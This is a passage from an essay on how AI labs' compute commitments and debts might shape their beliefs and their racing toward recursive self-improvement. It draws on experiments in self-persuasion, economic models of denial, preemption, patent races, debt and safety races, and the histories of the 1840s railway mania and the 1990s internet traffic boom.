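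One objection is that few people care much about their rank in a laboratory quiz. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) therefore studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign them to argue for or against a motion. Debaters' private estimates of relevant facts shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side. An earlier version (2019) also found that debaters became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accuracy.

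Random assignment makes this the cleanest evidence that having to argue for something can make people believe it. But none of the participants had invested anything. The effect came from having to persuade, and it began before they spoke. A founder preparing to ask for $10 billion may therefore become more confident before signing any contract, in which case comparing the founder's forecasts just before and just after signing would miss most of the change. Large commitments would still matter if they forced the founder to keep raising money and therefore to keep making the case.

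### How denial spreads

These experiments test people individually, whereas a lab has thousands of employees who talk to each other. Bénabou models whether colleagues correct or reinforce each other's wishful thinking.

Everyone in the model works on the same project and sees the same news about it, which is good with probability q. Each person then decides whether to keep working, at a personal cost of c, or stop. One person's work is worth θ<sub>H</sub> in total if the news was good and θ<sub>L</sub> if it was bad. The worker receives a share α of that value, and colleagues receive the rest. If θ<sub>L</sub> is negative, anyone who keeps working after bad news does damage, most of which may fall on colleagues.

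After bad news, each person in the model can accept it and stop, or put it out of their mind and carry on. People care, with strength s, about how their future looks while they wait for it. Ignoring the news therefore gives them a period of hope, but carrying on wastes effort and does damage. Unlike in the usual theories of herding, nobody has private information, so nobody has reason to copy colleagues in the belief that they know more.

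Denial spreads when one person's denial harms their colleagues. Suppose a company's strategy is failing and most of the staff refuse to see it. They will keep putting money into it, which makes the truth worse for anyone who does see it and gives that person a stronger reason to ignore it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. The effect reverses when colleagues' optimism is helpful. If they work harder than the evidence warrants and everyone benefits, the bad news is less bad and easier to accept.

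Denial has to overcome a handicap, however. People who habitually ignore bad news know this about themselves, so when they feel hopeful they can't be sure that the news was really good. It can become self-sustaining, in a group that could equally well have remained realistic, when

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>)

The left side is the hope lost to this self-doubt, and the right side is the harm that deluded colleagues do to each person. If the harm is larger, then for a range of values of s, people face the news when their colleagues do and ignore it when their colleagues do.

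For example, suppose the chance of good news is 80%, a person's work is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, and workers keep 20% of the value of their own work. The left side is then 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. Now suppose effort reduces a person's payoff by 1, s is 0.25, and the news is bad. Each person who carries on will lose 3, with 1 from the effort and 2 from their own share of the damage. The table compares that loss with the value of the hope.

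| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| How the future looks to someone who faces it | 0 | −8 |
| How the future looks to someone who ignores it | 10 | 6 |
| Improvement in outlook | 10 | 14 |
| Value of the improvement (× 0.25) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of carrying on | 3 | 3 |

Hope does more harm than good among realists, so everyone stops, but it does more good than harm among deniers, so everyone carries on, even though the people and the news are the same. The outlook of 6 in the right-hand column is the habitual denier's discounted hope, an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of −10. If workers instead kept 80% of the value of their own work, the right side of the condition would fall to 2 and denial could no longer sustain itself in this way.

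A second version of the model, about markets, includes past investment. Investors already own assets that they can't yet sell, such as half-built offices, when bad news arrives and they have to decide whether to build more. The loss from ignoring the news depends on how much more they build, but the comfort depends on everything they own, including what they built before. So the more they already own, the more tempting denial becomes. Other investors' denial adds to the temptation, because their building will push prices down further and make the true value of existing assets more painful to think about.

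This is the clearest account of how a capital commitment could change a belief, and it fits the labs in some respects. The labs can't easily get out of their contracts, rivals who overbuild would drive down the price of compute, and debt would make a bad outcome worse. Many lab employees also hold shares in their employer, as Enron's did. Enron's staff had an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, though they could have at almost any time.

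But denial spreads in the model only if carrying on after bad news does harm. If automated research disappoints and a lab can still fill its data centres with paying customers, another data centre may be a reasonable purchase anyway. Optimism about RSI would then be closer to what Bénabou calls group morale, which does little damage and isn't contagious. Whether denial would spread among labs therefore depends on what the chips would earn if RSI didn't arrive. The same circumstances can also produce either realism or denial, so two labs with similar contracts and evidence might hold quite different beliefs. That would make any general effect of commitments hard to detect by comparing labs.

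Bénabou also argues that beliefs spread mainly from the top down, because a chief executive's mistake can cost employees their jobs, while one employee's mistake barely affects the chief executive. Once people have sunk their money, bad news only makes them feel worse, so they have a strong reason not to listen. He therefore recommends that organisations protect dissenters before there is any bad news to hear. A lab that wanted an honest estimate of its chances of RSI would do best to set up a process for producing one before it signed the contracts.

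### From students to lab boards

Most participants in these experiments were students making one decision about imaginary or very small sums. AI lab executives have far more at stake, which might make them more careful or give them more to protect. They also have months to decide, and lenders and directors question them. The debating study suggests that experience and higher pay for accuracy don't remove self-persuasion, but even ten times a small payment is tiny compared with a founder's shareholding.

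The effects on belief are also modest, at four to seven percentage points. A shift of that size could matter to an investor who needs a 30% chance of success and thinks the chance is 27%, but it is much too small to explain why some people expect RSI within a few years and others don't expect it for decades. The effect may build up in someone who makes the same pitch hundreds of times, but these experiments measured it over an hour or two.

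A larger difference is that escalation research is about failure, and the labs have mostly been succeeding. In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division themselves gave it more than $3.5 million more than other students did when it had done badly, but only about $0.8 million more when it had done well. Labs' growing orders for compute don't count as escalation if they follow good results, because a neutral investor might have placed the same orders.

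It is hard to predict how a long run of success would affect a lab's reaction to a serious failure. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes an experiment in which people invested in a stock that eventually only lost money. Only those who had previously seen an irregular mix of gains and losses kept raising their stakes. People who had seen steady gains did not, perhaps because a run of losses was so unlike what they were used to. A study of mutual fund managers that Bénabou cites suggests the opposite. The managers traded more boldly after a good year, as if they had become surer of their skill, but were no more cautious after a bad one. If lab executives react the same way, each success raises their confidence and no failure lowers it, so they could become overconfident without ever having to defend a failing project.

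Wishful thinking may not favour belief in RSI. Employees with shares have a reason to hope that RSI is near, but those who think it could be catastrophic or take their jobs have a reason to hope it isn't. A lab might therefore overestimate the revenue from its chips and also worry too little about what its models could do. The experiments and Bénabou's model can't show which motive is stronger, though surveys of lab staff might help.

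The bank study suggests a better test than any of the experiments, which is to check whether a lab's forecasts change after the person who signed the contracts leaves. If a new chief executive with the same data and the same payments to meet soon lowered the forecasts for automated research, that would suggest that the old forecasts were partly due to the person who had made the commitments. A change that also appeared in the lab's private forecasts would be stronger evidence, since a new chief executive, like a new bank manager, has good reason to announce bad news early.

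## Models of racing when a firm has fixed bills to pay

A lab's contracts could change what it does even if nobody there changes their mind about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Economists have long studied how firms behave after making commitments they can't take back, but mostly with factories, patents and bank loans in mind, so applying their models to AI labs takes some extra steps.

### Buying capacity before rivals do

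Suppose, with invented numbers, that serving a customer costs a lab $4 in chips and $2 in electricity, and that competition pushes the price down to $5. A newcomer that still has to buy chips would lose $1 on each customer, so it stays out. A lab that has to pay for its chips anyway is $3 better off for each customer it serves, so it keeps serving them. A take-or-pay contract, which requires the buyer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, puts a lab in this position before the first chip arrives.

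Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can use capacity to keep rivals out, partly because they can't undo the purchase. Spence thought a firm might even build more than it needed and leave some of it idle, as a warning that it could flood the market. But flooding the market would hurt the firm too. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of university lecture notes, Dixit showed that the idle capacity in Spence's model depended on a threat that rivals had no reason to believe. Dixit wrote in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) that a firm's earlier decisions matter because they affect what a rival expects to happen if it enters. Capacity that the firm would want to use is therefore a better deterrent. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, later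 found that idle capacity can still play a part in deterrence, because rivals need time to build.

Data centres take years to build, so when a lab reserves chips early, rivals can't respond for some time. The reservation may also leave fewer chips for them to buy. But a commitment only deters rivals who know about it, so a lab has a reason to publicise its contracts whatever it thinks of RSI.

A large early purchase doesn't always protect the buyer. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1996) models fixed costs that a firm could save by leaving the market, which for a lab might include salaries. A newcomer can then build so much capacity that the established firm prefers to leave. To prevent this, the established firm usually has to start with less capacity.

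These models describe how firms compete for customers, which a lab could do without automating any research. They bear on RSI when a lab has reserved more chips than it needs to serve its customers. Another experiment then costs the lab little more than the electricity, so it will probably run more experiments than a lab that has to rent chips for each one. The effect is weaker when other companies want the spare chips, because each experiment then costs the lab the rent it could have charged.

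### Falling behind in a research race

In the simplest model of a research race, no firm can be behind. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms pay for research that produces a discovery at a random date, and the first to make it wins a prize. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking. Together they spend too much, because each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances of winning. That conclusion may not hold for AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracked every model version sold through a large online marketplace between 2024 and 2026, and concluded that firms invest too little in the race to develop new versions.

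Past work doesn't help a firm in Loury's model, so no firm can build up a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which past work does help. In one version, two firms have to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost, or stop. It learns what its rival did only afterwards.

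In this model, firms race hardest when they are close. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 5, and sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, costs 15. A firm with four steps left and no rival would take them one at a time and make 80. If two firms each have four steps left, both sprint. Each spends 30 for an even chance of the prize, so each expects to make 20. If one firm is one step behind, its expected profit falls to zero, and it sometimes sprints and sometimes gives up. If it is two steps behind, it gives up immediately and the leader slows down.

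The follower gives up because stopping saves it the cost of the remaining research, and a fixed bill removes that saving. If the firm that was two steps behind had to pay 15 a period anyway, it would lose nothing by continuing to sprint in case the leader slowed down, so the leader couldn't slow down. For a simpler version of the race, Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if firms could commit to research no matter what, a firm could even stay in while a more experienced rival dropped out. Compute contracts come close to such a commitment only if the chips have little value to anyone else, because a lab that can rent out its chips saves money by leaving the race.

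People who fall behind may also take more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players, acting as AI companies, choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe move costs something and advances a player by 1, while an unsafe move advances them by 1.5 but raises the risk of a setback. The player ahead at the end wins 100. The loser never suffers the setback, so a player who expects to lose has little reason to play safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

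### Why owners of an indebted firm like gambles

Shareholders are in a similar position to that player, because if their company fails, they lose their shares but don't have to make up what it still owes. Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two plans. The steady plan is certain to leave it with 110. The rushed plan has a 30% chance of leaving it with 200 and a 70% chance of leaving it with 20.

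| Average result | Steady plan | Rushed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 110 | 74 |
| Shareholders, if the firm owes 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Lenders, if the firm owes 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Shareholders, if the firm owes 20 | 90 | 54 |
| Lenders, if the firm owes 20 | 20 | 20 |

On average, the rushed plan destroys a third of the firm's value. However, if the firm owes 100, its shareholders get only 10 under the steady plan but have a 30% chance of getting 100 under the rushed plan. Lenders bear the loss if the rushed plan fails. If the firm owes only 20, shareholders bear most of the loss and prefer the steady plan. They prefer the rushed plan once the debt exceeds about 71.

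The pressure to take risks depends on how close the firm is to being unable to pay. If both plans were worth ten times as much, shareholders of a firm that owed 100 would prefer the steady plan by a wide margin. A lab such as Anthropic could therefore owe an enormous sum and face little of this pressure if it had enough cash and income. A cloud company or landlord can also be in the lender's position, because it takes the loss when a lab can't pay for capacity it has reserved.

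*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the classic account of the conflict between shareholders and lenders. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) added a rival firm. In its model, two firms decide how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. Extra output pays off if demand is strong and loses money if it is weak. Shareholders of an indebted firm can ignore the worst cases, because lenders bear those losses, so they want to produce more. The rival expects this and produces less. A little debt can therefore make a firm more valuable, even when its lenders understand the risk and charge for it. If both firms borrow, however, both produce too much and earn less.

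Brander and Lewis compare an indebted firm to a football team that is losing late in a game and takes chances it wouldn't normally take. But if extra effort pays off most in bad times, debt makes shareholders want less of it. Research aimed at RSI seems to fit the usual case, where debt encourages risk-taking, since it would pay enormously if it worked and very little if it didn't.

Racing can also lead firms into debt. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) presents a model in which each gain in an AI system's skill is worth more than the one before, so firms invest as much as they can. Its example of the pressure to borrow is Google, which had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026. So if the most indebted labs turned out to be racing hardest, the debt wouldn't necessarily be the cause.

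### When everyone shares the risk

A failed gamble usually hurts a firm's own lenders and staff, but some AI researchers worry about gambles that could hurt everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each of n teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

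Suppose nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, teams take every precaution. Safety falls as the number of teams grows and as losing matters more to them. It rises with μ, because skimping on safety makes less difference to who wins when abilities vary widely. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

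| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information increases the risk here because a leader who can see a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front, while teams that know nothing have less reason to. The table also shows more risk with more rivals, though Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than caution.

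This model doesn't include debts, but e is a natural way to represent them. Armstrong and colleagues interpret e as hostility between teams, but the formula depends only on how much a team loses when another team wins. A lab that could support itself with its other products might have a low e. A lab that couldn't pay for its data centres if it came second would have a higher e, however friendly it felt towards its rivals. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%.

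Teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer in either firm's interest, and both can hold back. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

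In a long race where firms can respond to each other's moves, holding back is easier to sustain if they can see each other's progress, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. The same openness can be dangerous when the race is a single sprint.

Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out debt and the cost of development. Adding debt could favour racing, because patient firms find it easier to hold back, and a lab with a large payment due next year can't be very patient. A disaster would also cost the lab's shareholders less if most of its future profits were already going to lenders.

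Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between three labs that each divide their compute among customers, research and safety. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen for the labs' best joint result would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

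The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and calculated how strong competition would have to be for them to choose that share. At that speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated risk by about 11 times the amount a lab would require to accept the delay if it had no prize to win. Gan attributes the whole difference to the prize for arriving first. Some of it could come from pressure to pay bills, which the model doesn't include, but nobody has tried to separate the two.

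### How bills can make a firm careful

Povel and Raith (2004) list economic models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, others in which it makes them less aggressive, and one in which it can do either. A firm short of cash can't easily pay for projects that will bring in money only years later. Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein found in the 1990s that supermarket chains with tight finances raised their prices more in recessions than other chains did. The higher prices brought in cash at the time but risked losing customers for good. A lab in the same position might use its chips to serve subscribers and leave long-range research for later.

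Lenders have reason to push the firm toward the steady plan. In the example above, they get 100 from that plan and an average of 44 from the rushed one. A lender who expected the firm to rush would lend only 44 against a promise to repay 100, or would require the firm to agree not to rush. The owners might well accept this, because ruling out the rushed plan raises the value of the whole firm from 74 to 110. Brander and Lewis leave such terms out of their model, but they find that lenders in control of a firm would usually produce less than shareholders would.

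*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

yearly revenue ≥ purchase cost ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × amount invested

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion upfront, lasts five years and costs $5 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% annual return. In the first year it has to bring in $20 billion. That covers $10 billion for a fifth of the upfront cost, $5 billion for the investors' return and $5 billion for running costs. If the data centre would earn $30 billion with every chip serving customers, the lab has to use two-thirds of the chips for customers and can use the other third for research. If prices then fall by a third, the lab has to use every chip for customers and has none left for research.

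A lab could ignore this for a while if investors covered the gap. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) argues that companies which don't keep getting more saleable output for each dollar will pay more for capital, and may eventually be unable to raise enough. That would favour products that have customers today. But investors paying for the chance of RSI might react badly if a lab cut its research, so the effect depends on who provides the money and why.

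A lab also can't rely for long on revenue from its existing models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a model version keeps only about 4% of its value after a year, so even a cautious lab has to keep developing new ones. It might drop speculative projects and concentrate on the next release, but if that release is a better coding model, it will also help with the lab's own research. A lab can therefore combine dependable revenue with progress towards an automated AI researcher more easily than a supermarket could combine profits with long-range research.

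Moving chips from research to customers might also cause less delay than one would expect. In Gan's model, cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 25% delays the most advanced AI from 18 months to about 22. The delay is short because extra compute has diminishing returns and the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months. A lab in serious financial trouble couldn't count on that growth, so its delay would probably be longer.

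As a lab's finances worsen, it could first become more cautious and then start to gamble. *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis, 1988) found that when bankruptcy costs are proportional rather than fixed, the relationship between debt and output can be U-shaped, with moderately indebted firms producing less than firms that have no debt or heavy debt. If labs behave similarly, one that can still pay its bills if it is careful will protect its revenue, while one that is likely to fail anyway will rush. Comparing labs by the size of their debts could then show no pattern, even if debt was affecting all of them. Comparing how long each lab could keep paying its bills if its research disappointed would be more informative.

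## Railways in the 1840s and fibre networks in the 1990s

British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecoms companies in the 1990s spent enormous sums building networks before they had the customers to use them. Both booms relied on forecasts of demand that simple arithmetic would have shown to be impossible. Both also ended long enough ago for historians to have studied who believed the forecasts, who made money from them, and whether the belief came before the spending.

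### Railways on instalments

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and many engineers thought the network was nearly finished. A company needed an Act of Parliament to build a new line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament authorised each year therefore shows roughly how much building investors had committed to fund. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology booms, gives the figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012).

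| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Yearly revenue per open mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Railway building took up 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848, according to estimates that Gareth Campbell cites in *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010). In 1847 railway companies spent about £44 million, when the government's budget was about £50 million. Nearly all of the money came from private investors.

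Investors could promise so much because they paid in instalments. Suppose a railway share costs £50. The buyer puts down £5 and owes the other £45, which the company will "call" in stages as it builds. If the price of a fully paid share rises to £55, the partly paid one is worth about £10, so a 10% rise has doubled the buyer's money. If the price falls to £45, the partly paid share is worth nothing and the buyer still owes £45. Campbell compared partly and fully paid shares in the same companies and found that their prices roughly fitted this pattern. People who obtained shares in a new railway in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading made an average of 107% on their deposits, beyond the movement in other railway shares.

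When share prices peaked in August 1845, almost 200 new railways had shares on the stock market, but together they had collected enough cash to build fewer than 20. Shareholders had only promised the rest. If a shareholder ignored a call for payment, the company could sue or confiscate the shares, and one company had confiscated almost a quarter of its shares before the boom began. Campbell found that shareholders were more likely to stop paying when a call was larger than the value of the share. Owners of partly paid shares could therefore sometimes escape their capital commitment by giving up everything they had already paid.

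### Counting coaches

The forecasts came from traffic takers, whom promoters hired to give evidence to Parliament. They posted observers on the roads along the route to count stagecoaches day and night, usually for two weeks. They usually assumed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach, then doubled the total because they expected a railway to tempt more people to travel. They also included freight, but did not double it.

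This method had worked well before. An earlier railway boom in the 1830s produced lines that cost about twice as much as planned, but by 1845 their revenue was close to what the traffic takers had forecast. Investors who held on were earning dividends of 5% or 6%, which beat most alternatives. Odlyzko uses this boom in *This time is different* (2010) as a counterexample to the rule that speculative manias always end in losses. He attributes the good forecasts largely to luck. The traffic takers' mistakes, which included ignoring people who travelled on foot and assuming that the economy would not grow, happened to cancel out.

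By the 1840s investors believed that traffic always beat the forecasts. Dionysius Lardner, a popular writer on science, had done much to spread the idea. In December 1835 he advised investors to expect a railway to carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. By June 1836 he had raised the figure to three times, and in August he told a scientific meeting that a fourfold increase was the law. A week later the directors of one railway repeated this in a printed report. Passenger numbers had risen a lot, but many passengers were travelling only a few stops, so they paid much less than the forecasts assumed. Companies reported passenger numbers as "traffic" and left shareholders to infer the revenue. For the lines of 1845 the traffic takers forecast profits of about 7% of the cost of building. Many shareholders took this as a cautious minimum and hoped for 10%.

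The forecasts failed because promoters of different lines counted the same coaches. The promoters of a branch to the spa town of Harrogate, for example, expected it to earn £20,000 a year. It earned £10,557, because by then Harrogate had three railways. This could happen without any traffic taker lying. Each forecast might have been reasonable if nobody else had built anything, but Parliament had approved 8,000 miles of railway in three years.

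Anyone could have caught the mistake by applying the method to the whole country. A government statistician, George Porter, had used tax records to estimate that stagecoach passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that gives 717 million miles by rail. At the usual fare of two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay just under £6 million a year. Freight brought in a little over half as much as passengers, for a total of about £9 million. Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines implied annual revenue of at least £24 million, and shareholders who expected a 10% return needed between £30 million and £60 million.

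The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, well above £9 million, because freight grew with the economy. The traffic takers' method therefore did not forecast well even when someone applied it properly. Odlyzko argues that investors had only one method with a record of success, and that it contradicted itself as soon as anyone added up the results.

One person, Lardner, came very close to saying so. In October 1846 he pointed out in the *Edinburgh Review*, a leading journal, that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to pay even a 5% profit, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He gave this about 200 words in a 25,000-word article, and investors took no notice.

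The boom also had powerful opponents, including *The Times*, *The Economist* and James Morrison, a member of Parliament who may have been the richest man in the world. They worried about where the money for construction would come from and whether other businesses would be starved of capital, but they assumed that the finished lines would make good profits. Morrison even campaigned against the excessive profits he expected railways to make, which is unlikely to have deterred many investors.

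### Experienced investors and long horizons

Most shareholders got very poor returns. Building cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue rather than 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. With all three, a line expected to cost £20,000 a mile and return 7% a year would return only about 2.5%. Investigators at the York and North Midland Railway calculated that its lines from before 1845 were earning 7.65%, those that Parliament authorised in 1845 were earning 4.15%, and those from 1846 were earning 0.07%. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

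Some people made money. Landowners sold at high prices, lawyers collected fees for the hearings in Parliament, and early subscribers sold out at a profit. Owners of lines that larger companies bought or leased on generous terms also gained. The public got a railway network years sooner than it otherwise would have. Honest companies, as well as fraudulent ones, had built lines that cost too much and earned too little. Many people blamed the losses on fraud, and George Hudson, who ran several of the largest companies, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders, but as Odlyzko argues, bad accounts only hid the poor returns for a while.

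Women and clergymen put up only 1.2% of the capital in the lists of subscribers to new railways that Campbell and Turner (2012) examined in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, although the losers are usually said to have been widows and clergymen who knew nothing about business. Merchants put up about 31%, and the top 1% of investors, mostly merchants and gentlemen, also put up about 31%. Railway directors and promoters did no better on their investments than other experienced people. This weakens the theory, examined in *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003), that wealthy Londoners set up the boom to swindle the provincial middle class.

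The list for the peak of the boom leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, which would exclude most widows and clergymen, and neither list shows whom the subscribers later sold to. The lists are good evidence that experienced people launched the boom, but weaker evidence about who ended up holding the shares.

Campbell (2012) argues in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* that investors were rational but short-sighted. He compared established railways with banks, docks and other companies over 417 weeks. The railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but the difference disappeared once he allowed for how fast their dividends grew over the next few years. Investors had apparently foreseen that growth, but they didn't foresee what would happen to dividends later, when new lines opened and competed with the old ones.

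Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether to call this irrational. Campbell's test can't settle the question because it uses the dividends companies later paid as a proxy for what investors expected at the time. But they agree that experienced people with their own money at stake forecast the next few years well and hardly considered what the industry would earn once all the building was finished. Odlyzko found that even Charles Mackay, who had written a famous book about financial manias, cheered the railways on. *The role of the media in a bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) found no evidence that the tone of newspaper coverage made the boom worse or ended it.

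### What the railway companies did next

Investors in the railway boom of the 1840s committed themselves to thousands of miles of new track because they already expected it to be profitable. They had seen the lines of the 1830s start to make money, interest rates were low, and the harvests of 1843 and 1844 were good.

The commitments mattered more once investors began to lose confidence. Investors stopped making new commitments fairly quickly, and the mileage that Parliament authorised fell by more than nine-tenths between 1846 and 1848. But they kept paying what they had already promised. Even in 1850, when shareholders had lost all enthusiasm, the companies spent more on building than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko writes that they had already put in so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for nothing.

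Finishing a partly built line can make sense even for someone who wishes the company had never started it, so it isn't necessarily the mistake that psychologists study as escalation of commitment. Suppose a line will cost £30,000 a mile, the company has already spent £20,000 of that, and the finished line will earn £600 a mile after running costs. The whole investment returns only 2%, but the remaining £10,000 returns 6%. Companies did drop some projects that were less far along. Several of the leading railways announced in October 1848 that they would halt much of their planned building, and by 1852 about 40% of the authorised mileage was still unbuilt.

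It's harder to tell whether the commitments kept investors confident. Many shareholders blamed the falling share prices on the calls for cash and expected a recovery once building stopped. They were partly right, since Campbell found that prices fell substantially in weeks when companies made calls. But the explanation also made it easy to treat every fall as temporary. Odlyzko thinks investors went on expecting large profits until companies cut their dividends sharply in 1849.

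*The Times* and *The Economist* had campaigned against the railway boom, but they too had expected the finished lines to pay, so that belief can't have come mainly from owing money on railway shares. George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North-Western Railway, was one of the most heavily committed people in the industry and also one of the more candid. In August 1846 he told shareholders that he personally doubted whether the company could keep up its 10% dividend, though other directors were still hoping for an increase. Some shareholders hurried out of the meeting to sell, and the shares lost about 5% within days.

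### Doubling every hundred days

In the early 1990s it was easy to find out how fast the internet was growing, because the US National Science Foundation paid for the main long-distance network, or backbone, and published its traffic figures. *Seeing Double* (1995), a post to the mailing list of North American network engineers, used those figures to check the common saying that the internet doubled every 12 months and found it accurate. But by then the government had handed the backbone over to private companies, which mostly didn't publish their figures. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995.

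Internet traffic grew roughly a hundredfold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996 as the web caught on, doubling about every 110 days. Growth then fell back to about a doubling a year, but people kept quoting the faster rate.

The most influential of them were John Sidgmore, who ran UUNET, and Mike O'Dell, its chief scientist. UUNET was one of the largest internet backbone operators and belonged to the telecoms company WorldCom. For years both men told audiences that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell predicted that it would grow at least another millionfold in five years.

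Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.6-fold in one year. Over four years it grows about 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for traffic that doubles once a year. The table compares the estimates in Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002) with what the 100-day rule would have produced from the same starting point.

| End of year | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
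|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

A company that planned for the figures in the right-hand column would have overestimated by a factor of about five after one year and more than a thousand after four. No company laid a thousand times too much cable, but the claim did harm because it led investors to believe that a builder could hardly build too much.

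As early as 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko) contradicted the claim that traffic was doubling every three months, putting growth at about 100% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko worked at AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, so a sceptical reader might have suspected their motives. They also had to piece the estimate together because most companies kept their traffic secret. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* later gave a check that needed no secret data. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown about 17-million-fold. Even with 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have had to use 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most were connecting through modems that managed 28,000 bits a second at best, typically for less than an hour a day.

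Some people defended the claim as a description of the network's capacity rather than its traffic. Odlyzko calculated that this was impossible too, because there wasn't enough fibre in the ground to carry so many links. Another defence was that new capacity would create its own demand. Switzerland's academic network offered a good test, because its link to the United States was badly congested until the network tripled its capacity at the end of 1998. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate. Over almost five years, traffic grew at a steady 88% a year while capacity grew at 165%.

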